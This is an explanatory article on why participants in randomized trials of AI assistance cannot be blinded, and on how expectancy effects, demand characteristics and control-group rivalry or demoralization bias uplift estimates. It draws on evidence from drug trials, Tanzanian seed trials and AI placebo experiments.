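# Expectancy effects in trials of AI assistance where participants cannot be blinded

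## Why can participants in AI trials not be blinded?

A randomized trial of AI assistance measures how access to an AI system changes what people can do. Researchers randomly assign some participants to work with the system and the rest to work without it, then compare the results. Specialists often call such a trial a human uplift study. Uplift is the change in performance that access causes, relative to a stated comparison, and it can be negative. Developers, governments and academics use these trials to learn, for example, whether a chatbot makes programmers faster or whether it would help an amateur plan a biological attack.

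In most of these trials, participants know whether they have the AI, a weakness that drug trials can usually avoid. That knowledge can affect how hard they try, how long they persist and what they later tell the researchers, so the tool's help may not be the only cause of a difference between the groups.

### A simple trial

Suppose researchers want to know whether a chatbot helps law students write better memos. They give 110 students the same client's problem and three hours to work on it. A computer randomly assigns 55 students to the AI arm, where they may use the chatbot, a web browser and a legal database. The other 55 go into the control arm and have only the browser and the database. (An arm is a group or condition to which a trial randomly assigns people or tasks.) Graders mark each memo out of 100. If the AI arm averages 68 and the control arm 61, the estimated uplift is 7 points,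 relative to students with ordinary search tools.

Those figures are invented, though 110 is a realistic size. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 people who run uplift studies. The interviews covered 16 studies, all but one of them randomized trials with at least two arms. The smallest study had fewer than 20 participants and the largest nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. Some control participants had basic internet search or other non-AI tools, while others could consult human experts. Any uplift figure depends on what the control arm can use, and the 7-point difference would probably shrink if the control students could phone a practising lawyer.

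Each student has two possible scores, Y(1) with the chatbot and Y(0) without it. The researchers want the average of Y(1) − Y(0), but they observe only one of the two scores for each student. Random assignment makes the two arms alike on average in talent, typing speed, fondness for computers and every other trait, including those nobody thought to measure. The researchers can therefore use the control arm's mean to estimate what the AI arm would have scored on average without the chatbot. Some chance imbalance will remain, and it matters more in a trial of 20 people than in one of 5,000.

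Once the students learn which arm they are in, they can behave differently during the rest of the trial, and so can the people around them. *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a guide to judging bias in medical studies, gives a hypothetical clinical example. In a trial that counts deaths, doctors who know which patients received the new treatment might give the two groups different additional treatments. This could badly distort the comparison in heart failure, where many potent treatments exist, but probably not in multiple sclerosis, where few potent additional treatments exist and none has shown an effect on mortality.

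AI trials look more like the heart failure case. A control student who feels unfairly treated can open another chatbot in a browser tab. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues to expect more of this kind of cheating than in a drug trial, where control patients probably cannot get the drug.

Even if nobody cheats, Y(1) is the score of a student who has the chatbot and knows it, and Y(0) is the score of a student who doesn't have the chatbot and knows that. Randomization allows a fair comparison of these two conditions, but it cannot separate the effect of the chatbot from the effect of knowing whether one has it.

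### Concealment and blinding

Trialists have two safeguards against people knowing the assignments, and newcomers easily confuse them. The first, allocation concealment, keeps the next assignment unknown until a participant has enrolled. Guyatt explains in *How to rate Risk of bias in Randomized controlled trials* that when concealment fails, the people enrolling patients know which group comes next. A recruiter for the memo trial who knew that the next place was in the AI arm could save it for a student who seemed good with computers. The arms would then differ from the outset, which random assignment is meant to prevent.

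The usual precautions for concealing allocation are simple. The IDEAL Collaboration's *CONSORT 2025 editable checklist* (2025), a form of the standard list of what a report of a randomized trial should cover, gives as examples a central computer or telephone service and sequentially numbered, opaque, sealed containers. Researchers can conceal allocation in an AI trial as effectively as in any drug trial by having the computer reveal the arm only after the student has signed up.

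Blinding takes over after assignment. It means keeping a person in the trial from knowing who is in which arm, and researchers have to arrange it separately for each kind of person involved. The familiar phrase "double-blind" leaves open which two kinds the writer has in mind. The checklist from the IDEAL Collaboration has an item for exactly this, with four roles as examples: participants, care providers, outcome assessors and data analysts. (Guyatt and colleagues count data collectors as a fifth.)

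Analysts are the easiest to blind. A colleague relabels the arms "A" and "B", and the analyst decides which dropouts and odd values to exclude before learning which arm used the chatbot.

An outcome assessor is whoever determines the value of an outcome, so the assessor depends on the outcome being measured. A grader assesses the memos, and the researchers can remove names and arm labels before she sees them. In a laboratory task, the assessor might be the person operating an instrument. But if the researchers also ask students how much time the chatbot saved them, the assessors are the students, who know which arm they are in.

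In an AI trial, the staff who deal with participants, such as trainers, invigilators and help desk staff, correspond roughly to the care providers in a medical trial. Whoever teaches the AI arm to use the chatbot knows which arm it is, and an invigilator can see the screens. Researchers can give these staff a script so that both arms hear the same encouragement, and they can avoid telling staff who only book rooms or pay participants which arm each participant is in.

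The participants are the hard case.

### The pill and the chatbot

A drug trial typically blinds its patients by giving some of them a pill that contains no drug but has the same size, colour and taste as the real one, and is taken on the same schedule. For trials that used blinding, the CONSORT checklist calls for a description of how similar the interventions were. Blinding is possible because the drug acts on the body whether or not the patient knows what is in the pill. It sometimes fails because side effects can give the drug away, but patients still have to guess which pill they received.

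Participants in a chatbot trial know whether they have been given the chatbot. Paskov and colleagues describe the interaction as "explicit, conversational, and central to task execution". In the memo trial, for example, the student types a question, reads the answer, decides whether to believe it and works some of it into her draft. The chatbot improves the memo only through what she reads and uses, so she could not benefit from it without noticing it.

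A sham AI, which researchers present to participants as AI assistance although it gives none, is not a general substitute for the placebo pill used in drug trials. Shams can be useful in shorter and narrower tasks. Over three hours of legal questions, however, a sham would have to keep up a plausible conversation without ever being useful, and many students would see through it within minutes. A sham good enough to fool them for the whole session would probably also help them with the questions.

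Control participants are usually told not to use AI rather than given a placebo. The practitioners in the interviews suggested enforcing this rule by monitoring the control group's AI use, handing out restricted Chromebooks and blocking sites at the network level. These measures protect the comparison from cheating, but each blocked page also reminds control students which arm they are in. A student who has read an ordinary consent form is also likely to know what the other arm is getting.

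Participants cannot be blinded when the AI is an assistant they knowingly talk to. Some other AI systems, such as spam filters and systems that reorder search results, work in the background, and researchers could switch them on for half the users without anybody noticing.

### Expectancy effects and demand characteristics

An expectancy effect is a change in behaviour or outcome caused by what a participant expects the assigned condition to do. For example, a student in the AI arm who believes she has a powerful assistant may attempt a difficult argument she would otherwise have dropped, and spend the last hour getting it right. Her memo improves, although the chatbot contributed nothing to that argument. Expectations can also make a memo worse, as when a student skips his usual checking because he expects the chatbot to catch every error.

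Demand characteristics are cues that participants use to infer what the researchers hope to find, and participants may adapt to them. Suppose the invitation to a trial was titled "How AI is transforming legal work", and the final questionnaire asks how helpful the assistant was. A student infers that the researchers want a good result and rates the assistant higher than he otherwise would.

A student may act as he thinks the researchers hope he will, even if he privately thinks the chatbot is useless. What he thinks they hope for and what he expects himself can therefore differ, and the two influences need different remedies. Neutral wording in the invitation removes a hint about the researchers' hopes, but it does little to change expectations the student already has from reading about chatbots or using them. In practice, both influences will often affect the results in the same direction,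 and their effects cannot be separated in a trial that only compares an AI arm with a control arm.

### What practitioners report

The interview study by Paskov and colleagues is useful because many uplift studies are never published in full. The team, led from the research organization RAND, approached 53 experts in the summer of 2025 and interviewed 16 of them for 30 to 70 minutes each. The interviewers asked what had gone wrong or proved difficult, focusing on problems specific to AI. Of the 16 studies the experts discussed, nine had been published and four were under review. The experts did not expect to publish the other three, for proprietary or security reasons. Two people independently coded each transcript, and the team sorted the material into nine challenges.

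Expectancy effects are one of the nine. The experts reported that blinding participants is often infeasible, so, according to the paper, a measured effect may reflect users' beliefs about what AI can do as well as the system's technical capabilities. On this account, whoever interprets the result has to choose whether to treat behaviour shaped by those beliefs as a distortion or as a normal part of using AI.

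Paskov and colleagues classify the problem as a threat to internal validity (whether the study identifies the causal effect it claims to) when someone reads an uplift figure as a measure of the model's capability alone. They classify it as a threat to external validity (whether the result carries over to other people and settings) when someone compares studies that framed the AI differently. For example, one trial may have introduced its chatbot as an experimental prototype and another as the best system available, so their participants would have started with different expectations.

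They also rate each challenge by how far it stems from the nature of large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Expectancy effects get the middle of three ratings, "LLM-transformed", which means that earlier randomized trials had the same problem but the standard remedies are inadequate for language models. The top rating goes to a problem with little precedent, which is that a company may alter the model halfway through the study. The middle rating seems fair for AI trials, though it may make the difficulty sound newer than it is. Trials of psychotherapy and exercise have never had a good way to blind their participants either, which is one reason AI researchers can learn from the medical literature.

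The paper discusses remedies only briefly. The experts mentioned blinding outcome assessors or analysts, which Paskov and colleagues call partial measures. In the memo trial, blinding the grader stops her from favouring the AI arm, but it doesn't remove the effect of the extra hour a student worked because she believed in her assistant. Even when the grader marks the memo correctly, the 7 points include that effect.

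The experts' other proposals don't offer much either. The paper matches nine families of solutions to the nine challenges, and only one, analysis after the fact, is matched to expectancy effects. It includes adjusting for participants who broke the rules and examining logs of participants' conversations with the AI. Logs can show how often a student consulted the chatbot, but they are a poor guide to how hard she would have worked without it, and the control arm has no such conversations to compare.

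The interviews show that people who run these trials recognize the problem and have no full solution, but they don't indicate how large it is. The paper does not report how many of the 16 interviewees raised the problem and, unlike for most of the nine challenges, quotes no one on it. Only one interviewee worked at an AI company, and the paper describes its ratings as structured judgement.

### GRADE

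People who act on trial results also need a way to state how far to trust them, and the most widely used system in medicine is GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). *What is GRADE?*, by the GRADE Working Group, traces the system to an informal collaboration that began in 2000. The *GRADE Handbook* (Schünemann, Brożek and colleagues, 2013) explains that reviewers rate the certainty of evidence, meaning their confidence in an estimated effect, separately for each outcome and across all the studies that measured it. There are four levels: high, moderate, low and very low. Evidence from randomized trials starts at high. *Completing ‘Summary of findings’ tables and grading the certainty of the evidence* (Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues, 2024) lists five reasons for lowering the rating: risk of bias, inconsistency between studies, indirectness (the studies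 addressed a somewhat different question), imprecision and publication bias. A serious problem of any of these kinds usually lowers the rating by one level, and a very serious one lowers it by two. Lack of blinding falls under risk of bias, the chance that a study's design or conduct pushed its result systematically away from the true effect, and it matters most when the outcome is subjective.

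## How does knowing one's arm change the result, and is that a bias?

When participants know their arm, reviewers who rate risk of bias have to work out which way that knowledge shifts the result. They also have to decide what counts as the true effect. Researchers disagree about this because some consider part of the shift a real consequence of giving people AI.

Suppose that in the invented memo trial, the AI arm would average 68 and the control arm 61 if nobody's behaviour depended on knowing their arm. Anything that then raises the AI arm's scores or lowers the control arm's pushes the estimated uplift above 7 points, and anything that does the reverse pushes it below.

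### Effort in the AI arm

When a student tries harder because she believes in her assistant, her extra effort raises the assistant's estimated effect. The increase is probably largest on tasks where people fail mainly by giving up, such as following a long laboratory protocol or fixing a difficult software bug, and smallest on a short test that everyone finishes.

Trust in the assistant can also reduce effort. If a student skips her usual checks and misses errors, the assistant's estimated effect falls and can become negative. Similarly, Bulte, Beekman and colleagues (2014) point out in *Behavioral Responses and the Impact of New Agricultural Technologies* that a farmer who hears that a seed resists pests may stop checking the plants for them.

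Some of this saving is sensible. If the chatbot writes a sound first draft, the student loses nothing by going home an hour early, and a trial that scores only the quality of the memo won't measure the hour she saved. Enthusiasm and complacency can also occur in the same arm, or in the same student at different times, so an unchanged average working time doesn't prove that expectations had no effect.

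### Rivalry and resentment among the controls

Control participants respond to their assignment too. Gary Saretsky described a case from American schools in *The OEO P.C. Experiment and the John Henry Effect* (1972). The Office of Economic Opportunity, a federal agency, was testing "performance contracting", in which private companies taught pupils for fees that depended on the results. Saretsky argued that teachers in the comparison classes saw the companies as a threat to their jobs and worked unusually hard, which raised their pupils' gains. He named the effect after John Henry, the railway worker of American folklore who beat a steam drill in a race and died from the effort.

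Thomas Cook and Donald Campbell, in *Quasi-Experimentation* (1979), called this compensatory rivalry, meaning extra effort by control participants who want to match the group that received the intervention. Rivalry lowers the estimated effect. If it lifts the control students from 61 to 64, the measured uplift drops from 7 points to 4, even though the chatbot is just as good. A professional translator or programmer who has to work without AI while colleagues use it has much the same motive as Saretsky's teachers.

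Cook and Campbell also described the opposite reaction, resentful demoralization, in which control participants try less hard because they are disappointed not to have received the intervention. If the control students' average falls to 58, the measured uplift rises to 10. People who volunteered mainly to try a new AI system would probably react this way if they learned they would spend three hours with a search engine.

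McCambridge, Kypri and Elbourne (2014), in *In randomization we trust?*, attribute both reactions to participants' disappointment with their assigned arm. They discuss trials that try to change behaviour, such as drinking or exercise. They count it as rivalry when control participants obtain an intervention outside the trial, which in an AI trial would mean using another chatbot. They consider it well established that participants often prefer one arm and that these preferences can affect outcomes, but they found few quantitative studies, so trialists have no standard correction for either reaction. The two reactions bias results in opposite directions, so they may cancel in one trial and leave a large error in another.

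### Dropout and hidden AI use

Randomization balances the groups at the start of a trial, but dropout can unbalance them. Disappointed control students may leave early, and the resulting error depends on which students leave. The estimated benefit of AI falls if the weakest leave, because the remaining control students have a higher average, and rises if the busiest and ablest leave. Scoring every missing memo as zero avoids comparing only the students who finished, but extra dropout among controls then raises the estimate.

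Antidepressant trials contain some evidence that expectations affect dropout. *Accounting for Behavior in Treatment Effects* (Chassang, Snowberg and colleagues, 2015) reanalysed six placebo-controlled trials. Participants knew they had a 50% chance of receiving the drug in three of the trials, and a 65% to 70% chance in the other three. All three trials with better odds had lower dropout rates than any trial with even odds. Within the trials, people on the drug and people on the placebo left at similar rates, so the drug itself doesn't explain the pattern. The evidence is only suggestive, because the trials differed in other ways and nobody had randomized the odds. Still, the gap between a 50% and a 67% chance is small compared with the gap in an open AI trial, where the chance of having the AI is 100% in one arm and 0% in the other.

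Covert AI use by control participants pulls the estimate towards zero. If a share *c* of the control students secretly use an equally good chatbot and gain as much from it as students in the AI arm do, the trial will show (1 − *c*) times the real difference. If one control student in five does this, a real difference of 7 points will be measured as 5.6.

The practitioners interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested an "amnesty" after the study, in which participants could admit to breaking the rules without penalty and the researchers could exclude their data. This would reveal some of the cheating, but excluding those participants would remove the most impatient or resourceful people from the control arm. The AI arm would keep people of the same kind, because they had no reason to cheat.

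### Doing what the researchers seem to want

*On the Social Psychology of the Psychological Experiment* (Orne, 1962) is the standard treatment of demand characteristics. Martin Orne wanted a task so pointless that people would refuse to continue. He gave participants a stack of some 2,000 sheets of random digits, with 224 additions on each sheet, and they kept adding for hours. Orne concluded that people who agree to take part in an experiment want to be good participants, so they look for clues to its purpose and try to help it succeed.

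The result therefore shifts towards whatever participants think the researchers want. In most AI trials, they will probably guess that the AI is supposed to help, which raises the estimated effect of the AI. Their guess is harder to predict in a study of whether a chatbot could help someone make a weapon. One participant may think the researchers want to show a danger, while another may think the company paying for the study wants reassurance.

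Two sets of experiments have measured how much such guesses change behaviour. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (2018), Jonathan de Quidt, Johannes Haushofer and Christopher Roth told participants which way the researchers expected them to act in 11 classic tasks from experimental economics. Mild hints in opposite directions gave bounds that averaged only 0.13 standard deviations, although blunter requests had larger effects. In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments* (2019), Jonathan Mummolo and Erik Peterson repeated five political science experiments with more than 12,000 participants and told some of them the hypothesis. Revealing the hypothesis did not change the treatment effects, and even paying people to confirm it did not change them consistently. These findings make it unlikely that a stray hint in an invitation could produce a large uplift. But the participants were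 mostly answering short online questions, with no researcher in the room. Someone supervised by an invigilator for an afternoon receives more cues and has more ways to act on them.

### Separating the tool from the belief

The previous section gave each student two possible scores, one with the chatbot and one without. We need four to separate the effect of the tool from the effect of believing one has it. Let Y(*a*, *b*) be a student's outcome, where *a* is 1 if she has the AI and 0 if she doesn't, and *b* is 1 if she believes she has it and 0 if she doesn't. The following success rates on a difficult task are invented.

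| | Believes she has no AI (*b* = 0) | Believes she has AI (*b* = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Has no AI (*a* = 0) | 40% | 46% |
| Has AI (*a* = 1) | 52% | 61% |

In an open trial, everyone's belief is correct. The trial compares the bottom right cell with the top left and estimates Y(1,1) − Y(0,0), which is 61 − 40 = 21 percentage points. That difference is the sum of three parts:

- the tool's effect when belief stays at 0: Y(1,0) − Y(0,0) = 52 − 40 = 12 points
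- the effect of belief alone: Y(0,1) − Y(0,0) = 46 − 40 = 6 points
- the interaction: Y(1,1) − Y(1,0) − Y(0,1) + Y(0,0) = 61 − 52 − 46 + 40 = 3 points

The interaction is the combined effect of the tool and the belief minus the sum of their separate effects. For example, a person who trusts the chatbot may ask it a fifth follow-up question, which helps only because there is a real chatbot to answer it. The interaction can also be negative, for instance if trust makes people careless with a tool that often errs.

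Because of the interaction, the tool's effect depends on which belief is held constant. It adds 12 points for people who think they have no AI and 15 points (61 − 46) for people who think they have it. If researchers could add an arm with a convincing sham AI, they would observe the 46% and could divide the 21 points into 6 for belief and 15 for everything else. They still couldn't divide the 15 into 12 and 3 without the success rate of people who have the AI but believe they don't.

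Researchers can hardly ever observe that rate with a chatbot, because someone who thinks she has no chatbot won't type questions into it. Researchers could tell her that the box on her screen is an ordinary search tool, or that a research assistant is answering her. That would change her belief about the help she was getting, but she would still know that she had help. It is therefore more realistic to treat *b* as a matter of degree. Researchers can make participants expect more or less from a chatbot, as later sections describe, but they can't reduce the belief to zero while people are using it.

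### The seed trials in Tanzania

Farmers can sow seed without knowing its variety, so an agricultural trial can include the blinded participants that a chatbot trial cannot. Bulte and colleagues ran such a trial in 2011, randomly assigning 583 farming households in Mikese, in Tanzania's Morogoro Region, to four groups. In the open trial, 141 farmers received an improved variety of cowpea and 147 received the traditional kind, and the researchers told them which they had. In the double-blind trial, 142 farmers received the improved seed and 153 the traditional seed, and neither the farmers nor the fieldworkers who dealt with them knew which kind they had.

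Everyone heard that earlier tests had found the improved variety more productive. The farmers had to plant all the seed on one plot and could keep the crop. The improved seed carried a purple protective powder, so the researchers dusted the traditional seed with it too. When they received their bags, 96% of the farmers in the double-blind trial said they didn't know which type they had. After the season, fieldworkers visited the farmers at home and weighed the harvest.

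| Average harvest | Improved seed | Traditional seed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open trial | 9.9 kg | 7.2 kg | 2.6 kg |
| Double-blind trial | 9.9 kg | 9.4 kg | 0.5 kg |

In the open trial, the improved seed produced about 36% more than the traditional seed. In the double-blind trial, the advantage was about 5%, which could easily have been chance. Farmers who knowingly planted traditional seed harvested 2.2 kg less than farmers who planted the same seed without knowing what it was. That is most of the 2.6 kg that someone who saw only the open trial would have credited to the improved seed. (The differences are calculated from unrounded averages.)

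Farmers with improved seed did equally well whether or not they knew what they had, but control farmers who knew they had traditional seed did worse than everyone else. This was partly because they sowed it on smaller plots, averaging 284 square metres against 349 in the double-blind trial, where the crowded plants had to compete. Farmers who knew they had improved seed more often planted it in good soil.

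The amount of household labour hardly differed. When Bulte and colleagues adjusted for plot size, labour, soil quality, and fertilizer or pesticide use, the estimated effort effect barely changed, so the researchers had not measured most of what the farmers did differently. Researchers who record working hours and mouse clicks in an AI trial could likewise miss most of what participants do differently.

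The paper doesn't establish why the controls held back. They may have been disappointed, which would be resentful demoralization, or they may have sensibly decided that ordinary seed wasn't worth planting on their best land. Bulte and colleagues had expected farmers who were unsure of their seed to make less effort than farmers who knew they had the improved kind, but the two groups did equally well. They speculate that taking part in a blind trial may feel much like being treated.

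The evidence is also weaker than the averages suggest. The paper's text describes the gap between the two traditional-seed groups as significant at the 5% level, but its table gives a p-value of 0.06, and 0.11 on a test less sensitive to extreme harvests. The gap doesn't appear in harvest per square metre. Bulte and colleagues reasonably prefer total harvest because plot size was one of the farmers' responses, but the finding then depends on one measure.

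Missing data are a bigger worry. The researchers had no harvest figure for 260 of the 583 households. In 163 the farmer never planted the seed, in 45 the crop failed, and in 52 the fieldworkers found nobody at home. The economist Berk Özler criticised a 2012 draft on this point in the World Bank's *Mind Your Cowpeas and Cues*. He argued that farmers who are unsure what seed they have received may be less likely to plant it, so leaving out non-planters removes some of the behaviour under study. When he entered a harvest of zero for every household without a figure, the two traditional-seed groups were nearly equal, at 3.52 and 3.51 kg. He also suspected that the purple powder had led farmers in the blind trial to think they had improved seed.

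The published article partly answers his criticism. By then the researchers had separated the farmers who harvested nothing from those they had failed to find. When they recorded zeros only for the farmers who harvested nothing, a 17% gap remained between the traditional-seed groups, but it was no longer statistically significant. The improved seed still had an advantage in the open trial but not in the double-blind trial. As for the powder, a farmer who said "I don't know" could still have had a strong hunch, and the researchers report no measure of how likely the farmers thought each type was.

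The trials are good evidence that knowing one's arm can change an outcome as objective as the weight of a harvest, but they are a poor guide to the size of the effect elsewhere. Bulte and colleagues call their trial an extreme case because the improved seed had almost no advantage of its own. When a tool contributes so little, belief will account for most of any difference.

### Why effort follows belief

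The seed trials apply an argument from *Selective trials* (Chassang, Padró i Miquel and Snowberg, 2012). The paper treats a trial as what economists call a principal-agent problem, in which one party depends on the unseen effort of another. The experimenter wants to learn how well a treatment works but cannot observe how much effort the participant chooses to put in. Effort is a burden, so a reasonable participant tries harder when she expects more benefit from it, and that depends on whether she believes she has the treatment and how good she believes it is.

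On this view, people's beliefs can affect a trial even if they are neither suggestible nor eager to please. A programmer who thinks an assistant is useless won't spend an hour learning to use it properly, and a trial full of such programmers may show no uplift from an excellent tool. The 2012 article accepts that an ordinary randomized trial is internally consistent, because it correctly measures what happened to participants with the beliefs they held, but the result is hard to apply to people with different beliefs. The article proposes letting participants reveal how much they want the treatment, a design discussed later with the others.

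The 2015 paper on antidepressants puts the argument into a formula very close to the decomposition above. Let *p* be a participant's chance of receiving the treatment and *b*(*p*) the resulting change in behaviour, on a scale from 0 to 1. A blind trial then estimates

E_T + *b*(*p*) × E_I

where E_T is the effect of the treatment alone and E_I is the interaction. The effect of behaviour alone drops out, because both arms of a blind trial have the same expectations. With the invented success rates, and behaviour halfway between its extremes, a blind trial would give 12 + 0.5 × 3 = 13.5 points. This is less than the 15 points that the tool adds for people who are sure they have it. Blinding removes the pure effect of belief, but it can also hide some of what the tool does for a confident user.

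Chassang and colleagues found signs of this in their reanalysis of the antidepressant trials. For paroxetine, neither the drug alone nor the change in behaviour alone had a detectable effect, but their interaction had an effect of 3.4 points on a 0-to-40 depression scale. When participants had even odds of receiving the drug, it appeared ineffective. For imipramine, an older antidepressant, the drug and the change in behaviour each had an effect, the latter of 5.1 points, with no interaction. These estimates rest on three trials of each drug and share the weakness of the dropout figures. But they suggest that the relative sizes of the drug, behaviour and interaction effects can differ between two treatments for the same illness, which is a reason not to apply the proportions from one AI system to another.

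### Which effect is the trial meant to estimate?

Whether the 6 points for belief are an error depends on the estimand, the precise statement of the effect a trial is meant to estimate. Expectation is a confound for some claims and part of the effect for others.

Suppose a developer claims that its new model makes people better at the task than its old one did. Participants who have heard exciting things about the new model may persist longer with it, but they would do the same with a worse model that had the same reputation. Those 6 points reflect the model's reputation, so they confound a claim about its capability.

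It is harder to decide whether the interaction between treatment and behaviour belongs to the treatment's effect. Chassang and colleagues count it as part of the treatment's added value, because nobody can obtain it without the treatment. They exclude the effect of behaviour alone, because people could in principle change their behaviour without any drug. Bulte and colleagues make the same distinction. If the chatbot's users will know they have it, this seems the right choice for AI too, and it makes the tool's contribution 15 points. An open trial overstates this figure whenever belief alone improves performance, while a blind trial, if one were possible, would tend to understate it when the interaction is positive.

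For an employer who wants to know what will happen if she gives her staff the chatbot, the answer is 21 points. Her staff will know they have it, some will work harder as a result, and the firm will get better memos whatever the cause. Özler made the same argument about the seeds, reasoning that any sensible policy would tell farmers what they were getting, so the open trial measured what a policymaker would want to know, and calling its result biased confused internal with external validity. The Center for Global Development's *Should Development RCTs Be Blind?* (2014) agrees and cites a study of school grants. When parents knew that a grant was coming, they cut their own spending on schooling by enough to cancel the benefit. A blinded trial would have shown the grants raising test scores, and a government that relied on it would have expected a gain that disappeared once parents knew about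 the grants.

Aid Thoughts' *When blind is not beautiful*, a longer version of the same post, adds that comparing a drug with a placebo can't measure the treatment's total effect unless another group knowingly receives nothing. In the invented example, comparing the real chatbot with a perfect sham would show the employer a gain of 15 points. To learn that the full gain was 21, she would also need an arm whose participants knew they had no chatbot.

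One weakness of the argument for counting belief is that it assumes people will keep the beliefs they held during the trial. Of the Tanzanian farmers who received improved seed, 58% said that the harvest was no better than the previous year's, and Bulte and colleagues expect such farmers to make less effort the next time. Office workers who have had a chatbot for a year will have formed their own opinion of it, and by then the 6 points may have shrunk or changed sign. An open trial lasting one afternoon measures the effect of access given what participants believe that afternoon.

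Extra effort also takes resources from other work. A farmer who gives the new seed his best plot can't use that plot for another crop, and a lawyer who spends an additional hour on an AI-assisted memo has one less hour for other clients. Bulte and colleagues therefore distinguish the effect on the harvest from the effect on the farmer's welfare, which requires subtracting what the resources he moved would have been worth in their other use. The employer would need to make a similar subtraction before treating all 21 points as profit.

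The distinction matters for safety research because expectation can be part of the effect of interest, even in a test of capability. Seven of the 16 studies in the interviews by Paskov and colleagues dealt in some way with worst-case misuse. If a government wants to know how much more dangerous the world becomes when a company releases a model, the relevant attacker knows that he has the model, and any confidence that keeps him going through a failed experiment adds to the danger. The access estimand is then the appropriate one, with the attacker's beliefs in place of the volunteers'. If the question is whether this model is more dangerous than its predecessor, expectation is a confound. One of the interviewed experts complained that people often confuse how well users perform with AI now with how well they would perform some years after a launch, when they had become better at using it.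 A statement of the estimand would have to specify the users' expectations as well as their skill.

Control participants' disappointment at being denied the AI belongs to neither estimand, because it arises from the researchers offering a chance of getting the AI and then withholding it. Suppose that people without AI ordinarily succeed 40% of the time, as in the table, but that disappointed controls manage only 37%. The open trial then shows an uplift of 61 − 37 = 24 points. The extra 3 points don't reflect the chatbot's capability. They aren't part of the effect of access either, because people who lack the chatbot in ordinary life haven't just lost a draw for it. If rivalry instead lifts the controls to 43%, the trial understates the uplift, at 18 points. An employer who gives licences to only half of a department may also disappoint the other half, but she should count that as a harm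 of rationing the licences, not as a benefit of the chatbot.

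## Does merely believing in AI help improve performance?

Researchers can isolate the effect of belief by comparing a sham AI with no AI. Everyone does the same task with the same equipment, and only the description changes. Apart from chance, any difference in performance must then come from what participants believe. In the notation of the previous section, this compares Y(0,1) with Y(0,0), which differ by 6 points in the invented example.

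The experiments on this question come from human-computer interaction, the field that studies how people use interfaces. Participants in the field's studies usually know which interface is new, so researchers face the same blinding problem as in uplift trials. They have found that people generally expect to do better when they think they have AI, but the evidence that people actually do better is much weaker.

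### Word puzzles

*The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (Kosch, Welsch and colleagues, 2022) reported two online experiments in which participants had 45 seconds per puzzle to unscramble letters into English words.

For the first experiment, the team recruited 369 people through Prolific, a website where researchers hire participants, and analysed data from 255. Most of the others had failed a check of whether they understood the instructions. Everyone read about three versions of the experiment and was then told which one they would get. The webcam group was told that an AI would read their pulse and facial expressions and choose puzzles to suit their stress level. The error group was told that the puzzles would get easier after wrong answers and harder after right ones. The control group was told that they would get no support. In fact, all three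 groups solved the same 20 words in random order.

The error group had higher expectations for its performance than the controls had. The webcam group's expectations were not clearly higher (p = 0.09), so that group offers a weak test of belief. The controls solved 70.6% of the puzzles, the error group 71.1% and the webcam group 67.6%. Based on the reported averages and standard deviations, the 95% interval for the difference from the controls is about −4 to +5 percentage points for the error group and −8 to +2 for the webcam group. A large gain from belief is therefore unlikely on this task, but a modest one is possible.

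The second experiment recruited 100 new people and analysed data from 75. Each participant attempted 40 puzzles with the supposed webcam AI and 40 without it, and half the recruits started with the AI. Before the AI round, participants also worked on five puzzles to "calibrate" the system. They expected to solve 24.4 of the 40 puzzles with the AI and 21.1 without it, but they actually solved about 24.5 (61.2%) with it and 24.3 (60.8%) without it.

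Kosch and colleagues calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data, and it favoured no difference by 7.7 to 1. However, the estimate is imprecise because participants' scores varied a great deal between the two rounds. The reported test implies a 95% interval of roughly −5 to +6 percentage points.

### Does the correlation show that belief helps?

Performance did not differ between conditions in either experiment, but it correlated with expectations. In the first experiment, people who expected to do well solved more puzzles (r = 0.25). In the second, people who expected more from the AI than from working alone tended to score higher with it than without it (r = 0.28). Kosch and colleagues treat this as partial support for the idea that belief improves performance.

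The correlation is weak evidence that belief improves performance, because the researchers randomly assigned the description but not how strongly each person believed it. People who are good at word puzzles may expect to do well. The second experiment removes differences in general ability by comparing people with themselves, but other explanations remain. For example, someone who had the AI round second may have expected and scored more because they had already practised on 40 puzzles.

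The random assignment provides a better test. It raised the average expectation by more than three puzzles, but the average score barely changed. If expecting to solve more puzzles made people solve more, the average score should have risen too, unless the effect was too small for the experiment to detect. Belief may still have helped some participants, but these experiments can't identify them.

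Kosch and colleagues use "placebo effect" mainly to mean that participants still believed they had been helped after finishing the task. In the second experiment, participants still rated the AI round above the other round after finishing both. This is good evidence about what people report after using an AI system, and it gives researchers who rely on such ratings reason to worry, but it does not show that the participants solved more puzzles.

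### A few milliseconds

*AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt* (Kloft, Welsch and colleagues, 2023) reports a difference in performance. The study tested 66 people in a laboratory. A letter appeared on a screen for a twentieth of a second before a scribble covered it, and the participant pressed a key to say which of two letters it had been. Each person did this 400 times in about 17 minutes.

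Participants wore electrodes on their fingers. The researchers told them that an AI would use the signal to measure their stress and adjust the pace of the task. The screen showed the AI as active for half the trials and inactive for the other half. There was no AI, and the pace varied at random throughout.

Participants thought they would get (or had got) 142 of 200 letters right with the AI and 130 without it, averaged across estimates made before and after the task. Performance data were usable for 58 people. With the AI supposedly active, they took an average of 604 milliseconds to respond and got 90.1% of the letters right. With it supposedly inactive, they took 611 milliseconds and got 89.4% right. In a statistical model, the estimated gain in speed was about 8 milliseconds, with a 95% interval of 4 to 12. For comparison, practice made people 23 milliseconds faster between the first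 and second halves of the experiment.

That interval is probably too narrow. As the paper describes it, the model allows some people to be faster than others overall but assumes that the supposed AI changes everyone's speed by the same amount. The interval's precision therefore comes from more than 22,000 key presses, although the experiment had only 58 people whose reactions to the sham could differ. The paper also reports that the average gain was 0.12 times the standard deviation of the individual gains. With 58 people, that gives a t-statistic of about 0.9, well below the usual threshold of about 2, so a simple comparison of each person's two average times would not have distinguished the gain from chance.

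Kloft and colleagues also fitted a drift-diffusion model, which assumes that people making a quick choice gather noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold. They found that participants gathered evidence faster when they thought the AI was active and also waited for slightly more of it before answering. The gain in speed looks larger in this analysis (0.74 standard deviations) because the model separates speed from caution. Kloft and colleagues suggest that participants may have felt more confident. This explanation is plausible, but the model seems to make the same assumption about individuals, so the analysis doesn't provide independent confirmation.

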